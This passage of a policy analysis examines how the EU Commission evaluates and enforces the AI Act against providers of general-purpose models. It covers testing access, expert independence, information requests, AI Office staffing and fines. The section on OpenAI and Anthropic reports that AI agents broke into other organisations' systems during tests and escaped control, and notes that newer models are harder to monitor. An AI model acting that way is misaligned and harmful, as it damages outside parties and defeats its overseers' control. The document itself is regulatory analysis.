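The Commission can test a model with its own staff or appoint outside experts. It can find these experts through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or take them directly from the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider their ties with any provider, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. For example, the Commission would have to consider SecureBio's current work for Anthropic before appointing SecureBio to test an Anthropic model.

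The access can include the model's weights, the servers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a test. The Commission may ask for everything the provider's own employees can see, as long as the access suits the purpose of the evaluation. This goes at least as far as AL3, the deepest level that Charnock and colleagues propose for outside evaluators. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the tests, which would help keep the Commission's private tasks secret.

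In return, providers can object to an expert if they give reasons. If the Commission reaches preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to submit a response of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. It can see the documents the findings cite, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file. Twenty-one days is about 15 working days, and the Code gives 20 working days as an example for a single evaluation, so a provider that wanted to answer the findings with a new test would probably have to ask for an extension.

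In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens proceedings. If there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market.

### Criticism of the draft and the final text

*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response to the March draft, supported the deep access, the power over logging and the interim measures, and made seven recommendations. The Commission clearly accepted only parts of one, on the independence of experts.

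| What Uuk recommended | What the final regulation provides |
|---|---|
| Stricter independence rules, including declarations of interest, removal of compromised experts and a year's ban on joining a provider afterwards | Experts must declare interests, and the Commission can remove them, but they may join a provider afterwards |
| Interim measures that explicitly cover models already on the market and remain available during proceedings | No explicit mention of models already on the market, and a power that applies before proceedings open |
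| Confidentiality for companies that complain about a provider | General protection of confidential information, with no specific rule on complainants' identity |
| Grounds and limits for periodic penalties, which grow until a provider complies | A mention of such penalties, without grounds or limits |
| Published summaries of evaluations, and a way for civil society to submit evidence | Neither |
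| Evaluation periods that match a model's complexity and risk | No rule on how long an evaluation should last |
| Access to versions with and without safeguards | No explicit mention of these versions, but providers may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation |

On independence, Uuk compared the draft with the rules of the European Medicines Agency, which restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. But because there are so few qualified evaluators, he would have let people come straight from AI companies until August 2028. The final text also allows such appointments, since it only requires the Commission to take past ties into account.

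The lack of published summaries matters most for the dispute over standards. If the Commission tests a model and concludes that the provider's elicitation was too weak, that provider learns what the Commission expects, but its competitors may not. By contrast, any provider can buy a harmonised standard and read what it requires.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post she published that weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des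 informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they take account of outside safety recommendations. It also asked how they monitor models after release and how they prevent people or AI from stealing them. Other questions covered copyright and training data. Mätzler reports that only providers of models with systemic risk received the additional questions on Article 55.

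*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The Commission has not published their names. Euractiv and Mondaq connect the figure with the copyright questions, so probably far fewer companies had to answer questions about evaluation. Virkkunen also said that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A company's absence from the list would therefore not show that the Office was satisfied with its tests.

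The published accounts do not mention questions about the number of tasks or attempts. Even so, a provider that gave outsiders one week with its model may have had to disclose that in writing to the authority that can fine it. This could lead providers to offer more time before anyone rules that a week is too short.

Officials' public remarks can have a similar effect. In November, Virkkunen called the use of outside experts to test very capable models an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That is roughly true for signatories of the Code, but the Act would let a non-signatory such as Meta do all its testing in-house. A cautious company might still use outside experts because of her remark, even though a court would follow the text of the Act.

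### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before the public learned of them. In those incidents, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Virkkunen later said that the Commission had learned of some other incidents from the press, and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

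By her account, the Commission sent the two companies further questions on Friday 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who put the Commission's approach in October. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

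On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Some argue that it applies only to models on the market, not to models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

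A weakness of the official's answer is that a provider has to take precautions before a test starts but would learn whether the Act applied only after something had gone wrong. The Commission would have a better argument if the agent ran on a version of a model already on the market, because the Commission treats versions from the same large pre-training run as one model. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

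### Whether the AI Office has enough people

About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Unconfirmed reports have put its evaluation unit at 36 people.

Forty people could not retest every important model. If a full check of one model takes four people 20 days for each of the four specified risks, it uses 320 working days of staff time. At that rate, ten staff who did nothing else for 200 days a year could check about six models. Ten providers releasing two models each would produce 20. The Office would also need staff to read Model Reports, answer providers and prepare legal cases.

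Outside contractors are building tests for the Office, and members of the 60-person scientific panel can evaluate models under the new regulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, whose members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, became the Office's lead scientific adviser. His role is to support model testing and evaluation. One adviser can improve the Office's tests but cannot add many more of them, and the panel is not a permanent laboratory.

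Some campaigners doubt that this is enough. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In November, Pour Demain and two other organisations wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results.

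The current staff could probably investigate a few serious cases well. A shared protocol would save them time on the other cases, because they could start by checking whether the provider had followed it.

### Early cases and the state of the art

Supporters of early enforcement expect the first cases to have a lasting influence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which is an AI Office contractor, said the first three to six months of enforcement were likely to "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). By early December, more than four months in, the Commission had publicly announced only requests for information.

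A reasoned decision could clarify the duty. Suppose the Commission found that a model had solved 11 of 40 tasks with three attempts and 17 with ten, and that the provider had reported only the lower score and hidden the higher one. The Commission could rule that providers must report both results and justify the number of attempts by what a real attacker could do. Other companies could apply that rule for years, even after models had become too capable for those 40 tasks to be a useful test.

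A decision would be much less useful for identifying the best available test. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each formal step in its investigation restarts the clock, up to a normal maximum of ten years. It might therefore decide in 2030 what counted as state of the art in 2026. By then, evaluators would have replaced the tasks and probably much of the elicitation.

Many disputes may also end without a public decision. If a provider agrees in a private dialogue to allow ten attempts, the AI Office has improved one company's test without setting a public precedent. The Office could publish anonymized summaries of such cases, as data protection authorities sometimes do, but the regulation does not require it to.

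The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also don't look like good first cases for this purpose. The parties would probably argue about whether the Act applies, whether the test environments were secure and what the companies had to report. A decision might set strict rules for keeping a model away from real networks, but it would be less likely to determine how many tasks a cyber evaluation needs.

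Early cases will therefore probably show what is clearly inadequate sooner than they show what is state of the art.

### Fining a provider without a written standard

A provider facing a fine could argue that nobody had told it what a sufficient evaluation was. EU law requires penalties to have a clear legal basis, and Article 55 defines neither "standardised" nor "state of the art". The Commission would also have to prove the breach and show at least negligence. If qualified experts disagreed about whether 40 tasks were enough, the Commission would struggle to show that a provider was negligent to use 40.

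But EU courts do not require a law to describe every possible breach. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had helped manufacturers organise cartels, even though the consultancy did not sell the products itself. The Court considered it enough that the firm could have foreseen, with legal advice if necessary, that its conduct was unlawful. An AI developer with a large safety team would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen that hiding its worst test result might be unlawful.

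The strength of a case would also depend on whether the provider had signed the Code. A signatory has accepted Appendix 3 and described its own methods in its framework and Model Report, so the Commission could compare what the company promised with what it did, without needing a harmonised standard. If a company relies on alternative means of compliance, the Commission would have to argue from the Act itself. It could cite the Code as evidence of what experts considered reasonable, but could not argue that the company had broken a promise to follow it.

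The Commission can fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, and a court could review such a fine without deciding what a good evaluation is. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information during its review of the WhatsApp merger. The first fine under Article 101 might well be of this kind, particularly since the Commission has so far relied on requests for information.

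The Commission therefore does not need a written standard to fine a provider that ran no adversarial tests, concealed a result or broke a specific commitment. A standard would matter in close cases, such as disputes over whether 40 tasks were enough or 100 were needed, or over which elicitation method to use. The Commission could reduce the risk of losing those cases by publishing guidance first and fining only for tests carried out afterwards, because a provider that had ignored a clear warning could hardly argue that the rule was a surprise.
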